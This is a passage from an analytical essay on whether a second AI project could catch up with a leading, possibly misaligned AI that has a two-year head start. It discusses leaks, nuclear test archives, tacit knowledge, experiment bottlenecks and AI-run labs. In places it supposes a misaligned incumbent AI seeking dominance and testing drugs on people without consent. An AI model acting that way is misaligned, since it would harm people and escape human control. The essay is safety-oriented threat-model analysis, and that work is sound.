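They also disagreed about how quickly rivals could copy the leader's products. Kokotajlo argued that if the leader's technology improved a hundred times faster than today's, human engineers elsewhere would still take months or years to work out how a product was made, and by then it would be obsolete. Davidson replied that AI should speed up copying as much as inventing, since copying is similar work with more clues. Kokotajlo turned out to be imagining rivals without superintelligence, while Davidson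 was imagining rivals with AI about as good as the leader's. Davidson's assumption applies once the challenger has matched the incumbent's intelligence, and Kokotajlo's applies in the two years before that. During those two years, the challenger's supporters might therefore do well to collect as many of the incumbent's machines as they can, even if they don't yet understand them.

A copying delay matters more the faster the incumbent's machines improve. Suppose the productivity of its best machines doubles every year, and the challenger needs two months to copy one. When the challenger finishes, the copy is about 11% less productive than the incumbent's newest machine, since 2^(−1/6) is about 0.89. If productivity doubled every month, the copy would be only a quarter as productive as the newest machine.

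The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* also notes that a secret project that sells nothing loses revenue, and that projects that do sell may overtake it. An incumbent would also need things it could not yet make. Advanced chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which has a strong monopoly. In the same discussion, Davidson suggested that ASML could refuse the leader's terms and wait six months for the second-best AI company to catch up. If the leader then tried to do without ASML, the second company could work with ASML and recover some of the lost ground. That would be less likely if the rival were two years behind, and less likely still if ASML didn't know that a rival was coming.

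The first AI seems likely to leak the most secrets early on, while it still depends on human suppliers and contractors, who would have drawings, invoices and sometimes spare machines. Its secrets would be much safer once its own robots could do all the work.

### Nuclear test records

Nuclear test records are an example of secret experimental data that latecomers would find hard to reproduce. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 2,056 tests by eight countries since 1945. The United States carried out 1,030 and the Soviet Union 715, together 85% of the total. France carried out 210, Britain and China 45 each, North Korea six, India three and Pakistan two.

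The Soviet Union last tested a nuclear weapon in 1990 and the United States in 1992. China continued until July 1996, with seven tests after the start of 1993, nearly a sixth of its total. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature that September. It has never entered into force, because nine countries that must ratify it have not done so, but most countries have observed it. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since then, most recently in 2017.

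The test ban treaty stopped both the United States and China from adding to their stock of nuclear tests. For the past thirty years, the United States has had about 23 times as many tests to learn from as China. If both had kept testing at the same rate, that ratio would have fallen. In *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, Kulacki (2025) recalls a 2002 talk in Beijing by a scientist who had played a key role in China's testing programme, and who argued that the two superpowers had wanted the ban in order to lock in their advantage.

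That was one participant's view of their motives, but other writers agree that China would probably learn more from new tests than the United States or Russia. Kulacki explains that each additional test yields less useful information, and China has run fewer. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on nuclear weapons, says much the same in Scientific American's *Resuming U.S. Nuclear Tests Is Reckless and Dangerous, One Expert Says* (2025). Rombach's *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026) adds that China's records are also poorer, because it used inferior measuring instruments.

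Old test records are still useful to weapons designers. Rombach writes that weapons research now relies heavily on simulation, and that scientists use test data to calibrate and check their simulations. Better simulation can therefore make a large archive more valuable, because its owner can learn more from it. Kulacki nonetheless thinks China and the United States may both now be able to develop reliable new designs without explosive tests. If so, the remaining gap in test data may matter less than one would expect from its size.

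The archive seems to have been hard to steal. Kulacki and Rombach describe China as still short of data three decades after the main powers stopped testing, which would be odd if spies had obtained most of the American or Russian records. Rombach thinks the shortage gives China a strong incentive to test in secret. The US government accuses China of doing so in 2020, but the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reports that nobody has independently confirmed this.

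Still, China's 45 tests were enough for the nuclear force it relies on today. The United States' far larger archive of test data did not give it a monopoly on nuclear weapons or let it dominate China. A challenger might likewise need only a small fraction of the incumbent's data to protect itself.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

The early history of nuclear weapons also shows why a leak may not be enough. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that much of the knowledge needed to develop these weapons is tacit, meaning it exists in people's skills and not in documents. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, quotes their definition of the opposite, explicit knowledge, as information that people can put into words or symbols and therefore store, copy and transfer. Riding a bicycle depends on tacit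 knowledge, since few riders could write instructions that would teach someone else.

*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* presents the two researchers' evidence to a general audience. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb design. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe and had Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to develop the original. Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American project. Iraq later bought much of the equipment it wanted but needed time to learn how to operate it.

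These cases don't show how much of the delay was due to missing skills. Mackenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the Soviet Union also had to produce the necessary materials in a country devastated by war. A challenger would have better analysts than any of these countries had, and could probably acquire some practical skills much faster. But even if all the documents leaked, it would still have to build and adjust the machines.

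MacKenzie and Spinardi mainly argue that tacit knowledge can die out. If experienced nuclear weapons designers retired without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent much of what they knew. An AI incumbent would face less of this risk because it doesn't retire and its skill at running a plant is stored in computer files, even if nobody can put that skill into words. But a thief who copied the files would also get the skill, which no spy could have got from the engineers on the American project.

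A latecomer that steals files to learn how the incumbent AI runs its factories might be stealing the AI itself. If that AI is misaligned, running the copy would create a second misaligned system to deal with. It would be safer to steal the plants' operating records and learn from those, though some of the skill might not be in them.

### The incumbent's assets by route

In the two-year case, the challenger starts with the published record and an ordinary industrial base. Its supporters can still trade with anyone the incumbent has not bought up or cut off. The table shows how the challenger might get each of the incumbent's main assets or do without it.

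| Asset | Copy | Buy or seize | Build or repeat | Do without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results published before the split | Already shared | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |
| Private experimental results | Yes, through a leak | Unlikely to be for sale | Yes, as fast as the experiments allow | Sometimes, through reasoning or simulation |
| Designs for robots and other machines | Yes, through a leak or by taking one apart | Only if the incumbent sells them | Yes, with new design work | Often, with a different design |
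| Manufacturing know-how | Partly, from operating records | Sometimes, by buying a working firm | Yes, with practice | Sometimes, with a simpler process |
| AI chips | Only the design | Yes, from other owners | Yes, with a chip plant | Partly, with more efficient software |
| Factories and power stations | Only the design | Yes, if they work for a new owner | Yes, but slowly | Rarely |
| Sensor records of past events | Yes, through a leak | Sometimes, from other observers | No | Depends on the goal |
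| Trust of governments and suppliers | No | No | Yes, through honest dealing | Only if it needs no partners |

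## How quickly physical experiments can be repeated

If none of the incumbent's private results leak, the challenger has to run the experiments again. Repeating two years of experiments could take far less than two years, because some of them could have run at the same time and others turned out not to be worth running.

The minimum replication time of a body of experiments is the shortest time in which a challenger could reproduce it, however much it spends. One can estimate it by finding the longest chain of experiments in which each depends on the results of the one before, and adding up the time each must take. With enough laboratories, the challenger can run all the other experiments alongside that chain. If the incumbent ran 1,000 two-week experiments and none depended on another, the minimum is two weeks. If it ran them in 40 rounds of 25 and needed the results of each round to choose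 the next, the serial depth (the number of steps that must follow one another) is 40 and the minimum is 80 weeks.

A challenger that is short of laboratories will take longer than the minimum. Its time T satisfies

T ≥ max(D, W/p)

where D is the duration of the longest chain, W is the total laboratory time the experiments need and p is the number of experiments the challenger can run at once. The 1,000 experiments need 2,000 laboratory-weeks. A challenger with room for ten at once therefore needs at least 200 weeks, even if no experiment depends on another. With room for 25 it needs at least 80 weeks, and if the work really does have 40 successive rounds, any further laboratories would stand empty.

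### What intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, lists five things that can hold back even a very intelligent system. The outside world moves only so fast, since processes in cells and animals take time. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are too few accelerator results to choose between the many theories. Some systems are so chaotic that even a huge increase in computing power would extend predictions only slightly further ahead. People impose constraints, such as the legal requirements for clinical trials. Physical laws also set absolute limits, for example on how many transistors fit on a square centimetre of chip.

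Laws and the need to avoid harming people may slow the challenger's experiments more than the incumbent's. Amodei points out that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people. A misaligned incumbent might test drugs on people without their consent, and a challenger that refused to do this would need longer to get the same results.

How quickly an experiment can be repeated depends most directly on the speed of the outside world. Amodei roughly estimates that experiments can take days or weeks on cells and months or more on animals, and that they often take years on people, or even decades when studying long-term outcomes. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that current AI training runs can last three months or more. Particle physicists have to wait for rare events. At Fermilab, near Chicago, they recorded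 the first possible signs of the top quark in 1992 but didn't have enough collisions to announce its discovery until 1995.

| Experiment | Time for one round | What can run in parallel | Successive rounds in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | Days to weeks | Many dishes | 52, at two weeks each |
| Animal study | Months | Many animals | 8, at three months each |
| Training a leading AI model | Up to three months or more | Several models, with enough chips | About 8 |
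| Ageing a material for two years | Two years | Many samples | 1 |
| Collecting rare particle collisions | About three years | Several accelerators | None |
| Long-term study of patients | Years to decades | Many patients | Few or none |

Running experiments in parallel does not always save time. More accelerators would shorten the wait for rare collisions, because each collision is independent of the last. But adding patients to a ten-year study would make its results more precise without making it any shorter.

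An incumbent with a two-year head start can't have finished any experiment that takes longer than two years. The slowest kinds of experiment therefore add almost nothing to its archive by the time a challenger arrives, even though they sound like the greatest obstacle to the challenger.

Amodei also stresses that many experiments must be done in sequence, because each builds on the last or on what was learned from it. A large project, such as finding a cure for a cancer, may therefore have a minimum length that no increase in intelligence can reduce.

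### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists have a formula for what happens when only part of a job gets faster. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work can go S times faster, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S)

If a 100-week project consists of 70 weeks of thinking and 30 weeks of waiting for experiments to finish, making the thinking ten times faster shortens it to 37 weeks. Thinking a hundred times faster shortens it to 30.7 weeks, and a thousand times faster to 30.07. However fast the thinking gets, the project can never go more than about 3.3 times faster (100/30). In Duraisamy's example, 40% of the work goes 90 times faster, but the whole job goes only about 1.65 times faster.

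Amodei assumes that powerful AI will work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 100 times, waiting takes up 98% of the 30.7 weeks that remain. A rival that thought ten times faster than that would finish only four or five days sooner. So in this kind of research, a challenger that thought more slowly than the incumbent could still keep pace, as long as it chose its experiments equally well.

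Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two AI systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did in hours the reading, hypothesis-forming and data analysis that would normally take a research team weeks or months. Robin identified a candidate treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, but it will still take time to find out whether the treatment saves people's sight.

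The weak point of the calculation is the 30%, which comes from how people do the project now. Duraisamy concedes that the analysis is simplistic because the bottlenecks may change. If better experimental design cut the waiting from 30 weeks to 15, the maximum speed-up would double to 6.7. Amodei expects such changes over time, including new methods that let researchers learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, therefore treats the strength of bottlenecks as something to measure in each field, along with the share of research tasks that AI performs and how productive it is at them.

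Amodei expects AI to speed up biology at least tenfold, producing 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. His main reason is that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, arguably drives more than half of progress in biology, and many of these discoveries don't depend on one another. He is very sceptical that a hundred years of progress could happen in one year, because experiments and new equipment need a certain number of attempts and each attempt takes time. This fixed delay matters far more to a challenger that has to catch up in six months than to someone planning a decade of research.

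### Why doubling the researchers need not double progress

A challenger could run millions of copies of itself to catch up quickly. If it doubled its machines, workers and materials, it could make at least twice as many goods, because the second set could do what the first set does. Trammell (2026) explains why research is different in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. If two teams do the same work, they produce the same blueprint twice, and the second copy is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if the work can be divided into different useful tasks, done at the same time, and the results combined.

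Economists already allow for some of this. The usual model of research, in the form that Chan and colleagues use, is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

where A is the level of technology, E is the research effort, β measures how much harder new ideas become to find and λ measures how much extra effort adds. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that λ can be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. With λ = 0.5, for instance, twice the effort gives 1.41 times the progress.

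But the equation sets no limit on how fast progress can go. With the same λ, a million times the effort gives a thousand times the progress, so a year's worth of progress would take less than nine hours. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such models only against growth of a few percent a year. The models imply that infinite labour yields infinite progress in a finite time, which can't be right if researchers have to solve some problems in sequence.

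Trammell's example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers will double its productivity in the next ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. A sufficiently accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, and better robots might later let them rebuild the whole factory quickly. Until they have such tools, only a limited number of engineers can be useful.

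Trammell calls the tools and methods that raise this ceiling "parallelization technology". Effective research effort is then whichever is scarcer, the raw effort R or the parallelization technology P:

E = min(R, P)

Once R is larger than P, another million researchers add nothing until P improves. Trammell thinks researchers were usually the scarcer of the two in the past, which may be why economists could leave P out.

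Trammell describes two bottlenecks in AI research. The first is serial depth. Some computations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs, but only faster chips shorten each run. The second is coordination, since a million researchers are useful only if they make different plans and learn from one another's results. Coordination may be much easier for AI systems than for people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and share code and experiment logs immediately. This could suddenly raise the limit by a lot. But copies of the same system tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Bohr did.

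What happens after full automation depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research effort grows, it never holds anyone back, and the usual model's predictions stand.
- If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, only later.
- If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but will not make it rise indefinitely.

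The difference matters for a latecomer, because a two-year gap does far more damage under explosive growth than under exponential growth.

Nobody knows which case holds. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model called NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents will mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and see how far that point moves. The test would have to separate the effect of crowding from the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. Researchers could also study whether people could have found past improvements in any order, or only one after another.

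Such tests would probably be too optimistic about biology or materials science. Training a small model takes little time, and faster chips shorten it further, but they don't speed up an experiment on mice. A challenger should have little trouble developing the coordination methods, because they are mostly software and know-how, and it can devise them as well as the incumbent can.

### The price of hurrying

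Economists began to study the price of faster research in the 1960s. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, looks back on that work, which began with a study of American weapons projects with M. J. Peck. They found that a developer can save time by assigning more people, by starting the next test before the last one has yielded all its information, or by trying several approaches at once. Beyond a certain point, all of these cost more. This is the research version of time compression diseconomies. (General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, disagreed and insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest.)

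Scherer discusses an example by the economist Richard Nelson. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months, and has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A poor design needs another $100 million and 50 months. If the air force builds several prototypes at once and picks a good design if it finds one, Nelson's assumptions give these averages:

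| Prototypes built at once | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90 million | 58 months |
| 2 | $88 million | 51 months |
| 3 | $91 million | 46 months |
| 5 | $104 million | 42 months |
| 20 | $250 million | 40 months |
| 1, already known to be good | $60 million | 40 months |

In the second row, the faster plan is also slightly cheaper, which fits Schriever's view. Beyond that row, faster plans cost more. No amount of spending brings the time below 40 months, because a good design still has to go through two 20-month stages. A latecomer that knows which design worked can reach this minimum for $60 million, less than a quarter of the price of the 20-prototype plan.

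Scherer also worked out the cheapest way to spread trials over time. If each trial has a 5% chance of success and the developer wants a 95% chance overall, the best plan for six periods is to run 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 trials, stopping after a success. That is 60 trials at most, but only about 23 on average. A developer in a hurry would run all 60 in the first period and have an answer in one period instead of an average of three, at 2.6 times the expected cost. Scherer found that running trials in parallel becomes more worthwhile as the benefits of success grow, and surviving a hostile superintelligence would be a very large benefit.

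However, running trials in sequence makes more sense when each result helps the developer choose the next trial. Sixty simultaneous trials can then be a poor substitute for six rounds of ten, because the developer can't use early results to plan later trials.

*The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage* (Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky, 2007) formally models competition between firms that face time compression diseconomies. The model assumes diminishing returns to effort. Suppose, for example, that the speed of a project rises with the square root of the effort put into it. Finishing in half the time then takes four times the effort for half as long, so the total cost doubles. Finishing in a tenth of the time costs ten times as much.

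Diminishing returns therefore affect both whether a rival imitates and how long imitation takes. A firm will not pay ten times the normal cost to copy a product that would never earn that money back. In the model, a lasting advantage doesn't necessarily bring better performance. Outside the model, for example, an incumbent could spend so much on rushing its experiments that it has little left for factories.

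Price alone is unlikely to deter a challenger fighting for its existence, though it might lack the resources. Even with unlimited resources, it would still face the 40 months in Nelson's example, because a chain of dependent experiments takes a minimum time that more spending cannot reduce. Under the square-root rule, by contrast, enough spending could meet any deadline.

### What a follower can skip

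These limits all apply to the incumbent too, so slow experiments preserve its lead in time but don't lengthen it. An incumbent that starts a line of research two years early finishes each step two years early, however many slow steps there are.

Two years is also the longest that experiments alone can delay the challenger, provided its equipment is as good as the incumbent's was, because at worst it can repeat the incumbent's programme step by step.

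A later AI can often develop the same technology faster than the first AI did, because it may know what worked. Suppose the first AI took 80 weeks to develop a new battery, running 40 two-week rounds of experiments, and 30 of those rounds were dead ends. A later AI that knows which ten rounds were useful needs only 20 weeks.

Inventors have often tested many candidates that failed. Scherer mentions that Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for lamp filaments, and that DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon, only five of which went on to further experiments. A drug designer looking for a way to stop the body rejecting transplanted organs explored 367 molecules before finding a promising one. These numbers overstate the time a follower would save, since a laboratory can test many materials at once, but they give a better idea of the work it would save.

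The challenger may need even less than 20 weeks. An experiment can depend on an earlier one because the researcher needs the earlier result to decide what to try next, or because the researcher needs something the earlier experiment produced. A challenger that already has the results can ignore the first kind of dependence. If the ten successful rounds of battery experiments settled choices such as material and temperature, the challenger could check all ten at the same time, in two weeks. But if each round used a compound made in the previous one, the challenger would still need 20 weeks unless it could get the compounds elsewhere.

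If the incumbent has a two-year head start, how quickly a challenger catches up depends heavily on how well the incumbent hides its work. An incumbent that runs two-week rounds completes 52 in two years. If a quarter of them succeed, it makes 13 advances in that time and another every eight weeks afterwards. A challenger that could avoid every dead end would make an advance every two weeks and catch up in about 35 weeks. If it could recognise only half of the dead ends, it would need five weeks for each advance and about 173 weeks to catch up. If it could recognise none, it would never catch up while both kept going at the same pace.

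A challenger that skips every method the incumbent abandoned could also miss one that would suit its smaller resources better. When the United States was building the first atomic bomb, it supported five ways of producing the material, and their ranking by apparent promise changed several times. In November 1942 it gave up on one of them, separating uranium in centrifuges, which Scherer notes later became the method that poorer countries preferred.

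### Usual length and minimum length

The minimum time needed to repeat an experiment is the time the process itself takes. It is easy to overestimate this by using the time the experiment took in the past, which may include waiting for money, permission, enough patients to volunteer, or the right idea.

Research can take far longer than it physically has to. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, much faster than usual, and Amodei thinks they arguably should have done it in about two. Many clinical trials are long and large because the drugs barely work, which makes any benefit hard to detect. As a rule, the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the size of the effect. A drug with ten times the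 effect needs about a hundredth as many patients, and recruiting them may take much less time.

Engineers can often test how a material ages more quickly by heating it. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions go about twice as fast for every 10°C, so a sample kept 30°C warmer than normal would age two years in three months. But this works only if heat speeds up the process that matters and doesn't start a new one, such as melting the glue.

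One of the longest experiments in biology could not be sped up without changing its results. In 1988 Richard Lenski began growing populations of the bacterium *E. coli* to watch them evolve, and they reached 50,000 generations in 2010. Each day, his team moved a hundredth of each population into fresh food, which allowed between six and seven doublings before the food ran out. In a rich broth, *E. coli* can double every 20 minutes, so 50,000 generations would take less than two years instead of 22. But the bacteria would evolve differently, because they would adapt to a constant supply of food instead of one that ran out every day. A challenger that wanted Lenski's results would have to wait much longer than two years or obtain his frozen samples.

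## How far reasoning and simulation can replace experiments

A challenger doesn't have to repeat an experiment if it can work out the result. Engineers can calculate how much load a new bridge design will bear without building trial versions, because other people measured the strength of steel long ago. If a superintelligence could likewise work out most of what the incumbent learned in its laboratories, two years of private results would give the incumbent little advantage.

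Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence would think better than people do, and so would need far fewer experiments and less time to run them. They accept that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. Their argument appears in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

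### Ways to need fewer experiments

The easiest way to replace a new experiment is to find the answer in existing observations. If they don't contain it, a superintelligence could look for a quicker test that is about as reliable.

An AI could also run many quick but unreliable tests at once. If each test gives the right answer 70% of the time, the majority result of 25 independent tests is right about 98% of the time. But this doesn't work if all the tests share a flaw. For example, a drug that cures mice but not people will look good in all 25 mouse experiments.

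Another method is to test many things together and work out their separate effects afterwards. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A chemist could give each compound a different ten-digit binary number and mix ten pools, one for each digit position, each containing every compound with a 1 in that position. The right compound's number has a 1 in each position whose pool kills the bacterium and a 0 in the others. Ten tests replace about a thousand, and all ten can run on the same day. The compounds might react with one another and confuse the results, but Yudkowsky and Soares think running fewer tests is worth the extra analysis for anyone who can think quickly and with little effort.

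Sometimes a builder can skip the test and make something that works whichever hypothesis is true. By one account, engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that allowed for Einstein's theory of relativity and one that didn't. This takes little extra work if a switch can deal with each uncertainty. It takes much more if the answers change the whole design, because ten independent yes-or-no questions then require 1,024 designs. A safety margin can also make up for missing knowledge. A challenger that doesn't know exactly how strong a new alloy is can make the part twice as thick, but this uses more material, and the challenger has less material than the incumbent.

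Fast-thinking machines would have plenty of time to look for such shortcuts. Another page of the supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, estimates from the speed of transistors that machines could think 10,000 times faster than people. At that speed, a machine could do about 380 years' worth of human thinking during a two-week experiment. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a critic of Amodei's essay doubts that anyone can be confident a bottleneck is unavoidable, because AI systems could think about it far more than humanity has thought about any topic.

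### The human genome and general relativity

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project, an international effort to sequence human DNA, as one example. Researchers expected it to take fifteen years and $3 billion. They finished two years early and $300 million under budget, and mapped most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment.

The researchers who first sequenced the human genome sped up their experiments but still had to run them. Nobody could have worked out the sequence by reasoning alone, because evolution could have produced countless others. The example does favour latecomers, since a laboratory with modern machines can now read a human genome in about a day, though a challenger would first have to get the machines.

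Einstein's general theory of relativity is a better example of reasoning without new experiments. The theory, which Einstein completed in 1915, explained a slow drift in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured decades earlier and that Newton's theory couldn't account for. Expeditions organised by Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington tested it on new data in 1919, by photographing stars near the eclipsed Sun to see how far the Sun bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that careful thinkers could tell the theory was right before the eclipse. In their view, scientists insist on new observations mainly to protect themselves against hindsight, bias and cheating.

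Yudkowsky and Soares say the eclipse test came eight years after Einstein's theory. But that counts from a prediction he made in 1911, before he had the full theory. His 1911 figure for the bending of light was half the correct one, so a good eclipse photograph in 1912 would have counted against him. He found the correct figure in 1915 by reasoning, years before anyone measured it, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. But reasoning had also left one of the best physicists in history with the wrong figure for four years.

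Mercury's drift had also misled an earlier astronomer. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in Uranus's orbit to work out where an unknown planet must be, and observers found Neptune almost exactly there. In 1859 he explained Mercury's drift in the same way, by proposing a planet closer to the Sun. Astronomers named it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. A superintelligence would presumably have been less confident about Vulcan, but it would still have needed a telescope or a better theory to rule it out.

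The measurements of Mercury were public, so anyone clever enough could have used them. But a challenger could not reason from measurements that only the incumbent had.

### Where reasoning runs out

In particle physics, where data are too scarce to choose between the theories, Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows why. For two theories A and B,

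P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The left side is how much more likely A is than B once the data are in. The first ratio on the right is how much more likely A was beforehand, and the second is how much better A predicted the data. If both theories predict every collision so far equally well, the second ratio is 1 and the data don't change the odds. A better thinker might notice a difference in their predictions that everyone else had missed, or find that one theory contradicts itself. If neither exists, only new collisions can help decide between the theories.

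In chaotic systems, small errors grow until they ruin the forecast. If the error doubles every T days, starts at ε and becomes intolerable at L, the forecast is useful for

t = T × log₂(L/ε)

If forecast errors double every day, measurements twice as accurate extend a useful forecast by one day, and measurements a thousand times as accurate extend it by about ten. A challenger can't overcome this limit through reasoning, but the incumbent also gains little from better measurements.

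Even when scientists know the physical laws exactly, a simulation can be slower than the experiment. A computer simulating the movement of a protein's atoms typically advances about two millionths of a billionth of a second per step. One second of movement takes 500 trillion steps, and each step depends on the result of the one before. If each step takes a millionth of a second to compute, it would take about 16 years to simulate what a biologist could observe in one second.

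Cruder simulations are faster, but somebody has to check that they leave out nothing important. In Understanding AI's *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, a researcher reports that the advantage of AI methods usually disappeared when they were compared fairly with the best conventional numerical methods. According to the same article, Google DeepMind announced 2.2 million predicted crystal structures in 2023, and materials scientists who examined them found "mostly junk". Much stronger AI systems have appeared since, so these failures are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could simulate. But a challenger with millions of predicted materials would still need some way to find the good ones.

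### What AlphaFold needed

The best-known case of AI replacing experiments is the prediction of protein structures. A protein is a long chain that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does. Biologists have been finding these shapes by experiment since the 1950s. By 2022 the public archive, the Protein Data Bank, had nearly 200,000 structures from at least 60,000 structural biologists, according to *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*. An estimate in *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* puts the cost of repeating this work at around $19 billion, or roughly $100,000 per structure.

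Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on most of the structures in the Protein Data Bank archive, those released up to April 2018. The system could then predict the shapes of many other proteins from their chemical sequences alone, often with high accuracy. The first release of its database contained over 360,000 predictions, about twice as many structures as biologists had determined in more than sixty years.

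AlphaFold made many new experiments unnecessary, but it depended on decades of earlier ones. *PDBe and PDBe‐KB* states that AlphaFold would not have been possible without them. Biologists also still need experiments to find its mistakes. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes how researchers keep comparing its predictions with large numbers of experimental structures.

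AlphaFold might have needed far fewer protein structures than it was trained on. *OpenFold* rebuilt AlphaFold 2, matched its accuracy, and retrained it on much smaller and less varied sets of proteins. The model still predicted unfamiliar shapes well, even when trained on almost no examples of certain common structural elements. An incumbent with twice as many ordinary protein structures as the public archive might therefore predict unfamiliar shapes hardly any better than a challenger with only the archive.

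Predicting how a small molecule, such as a drug, attaches to a protein is harder. The Runs N' Poses benchmark, described in *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding* (2026), tests this on 2,600 examples from the Protein Data Bank. On the full benchmark, AlphaFold 3 succeeded 74.4% of the time and a newer model, Pearl, 85.2%, according to *Pearl* (2025). But on 90 molecules from the cases least like anything in the training data, AlphaFold 3 succeeded 29% of the time and newer models between 16% and 29%, according to *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (2026).

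These two sets of results aren't directly comparable because the higher figures count the best of five attempts, while the lower ones count only the attempt with the model's highest confidence score. The drop still seems too large for this difference to explain all of it. However, *SigmaDock* (2025) notes that on a different test set, AlphaFold 3's reported accuracy was lower for more familiar cases.

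Models that predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein also seem to rely on similar cases memorized from their training data. *MIRAGE* (2026) reproduces an earlier finding that models given only the drug, or only the protein, do as well as models given both. A model that had learned the physics of binding should do better when given both.

A superintelligence could calculate from physical laws, not only learn from examples, so the failures of these models don't limit what it could do. But they suggest where private data would be most valuable. If the incumbent had spent two years measuring how unfamiliar molecules bind to unfamiliar proteins, the challenger might find little in the public archive to replace those results.

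### AI-directed laboratories

Researchers have started to let AI systems choose which experiments to run. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 design experiments for a robotic laboratory at Ginkgo Bioworks, to find cheaper ways of making proteins in a mixture of cell extract and chemicals, without living cells. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, the robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to plan the next round.

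The laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. The cost of making one standard protein fell to $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. Not all of the gain carried over to other proteins. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six were clearly visible in a standard test.

Each batch normally needed 20 hours to react, so six rounds needed only about five days of reaction time. People spent much of the rest of the six months preparing the chemicals, writing the robots' instructions, buying new ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and improving the DNA and cell extract. The last three rounds took just two months. A challenger with better automation could probably repeat such a programme in much less than six months.

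The project also gives some evidence on how far reasoning can replace testing. GPT-5 suggested several ingredients that had been critical to another group's low-cost recipe before the team showed it that group's paper. But the team also had an AI model, acting as a senior scientist, grade many of GPT-5's designs before testing, and some of the best mixtures came from designs with low grades, so the team still needed tests to find them.

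Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a 2026 project in which two Claude models designed proteins to stick to 15 chosen targets. People wrote the initial instructions but had little part in the designs, and two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, tested the proteins in the laboratory. pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task* reports that 26.7% of one model's designs and 22.6% of the other's worked, and that Claude found a working design for 14 of the 15 targets. The success rate ranged from 90% on some targets to zero on others.

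eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40% of Claude's designs for one target worked, compared with 3.7% of those that people had entered in an earlier competition. If designs succeed or fail independently, someone with a 3.7% success rate has to test about 80 to be 95% sure of finding one that works, while someone with a 40% success rate has to test only six. Better design saves a lot of laboratory capacity, which a challenger may be short of. It saves less time, because a large enough laboratory can test 80 designs at once.

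Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* quotes Stanford researcher James Zou, who says automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate.

### A discovery in old data

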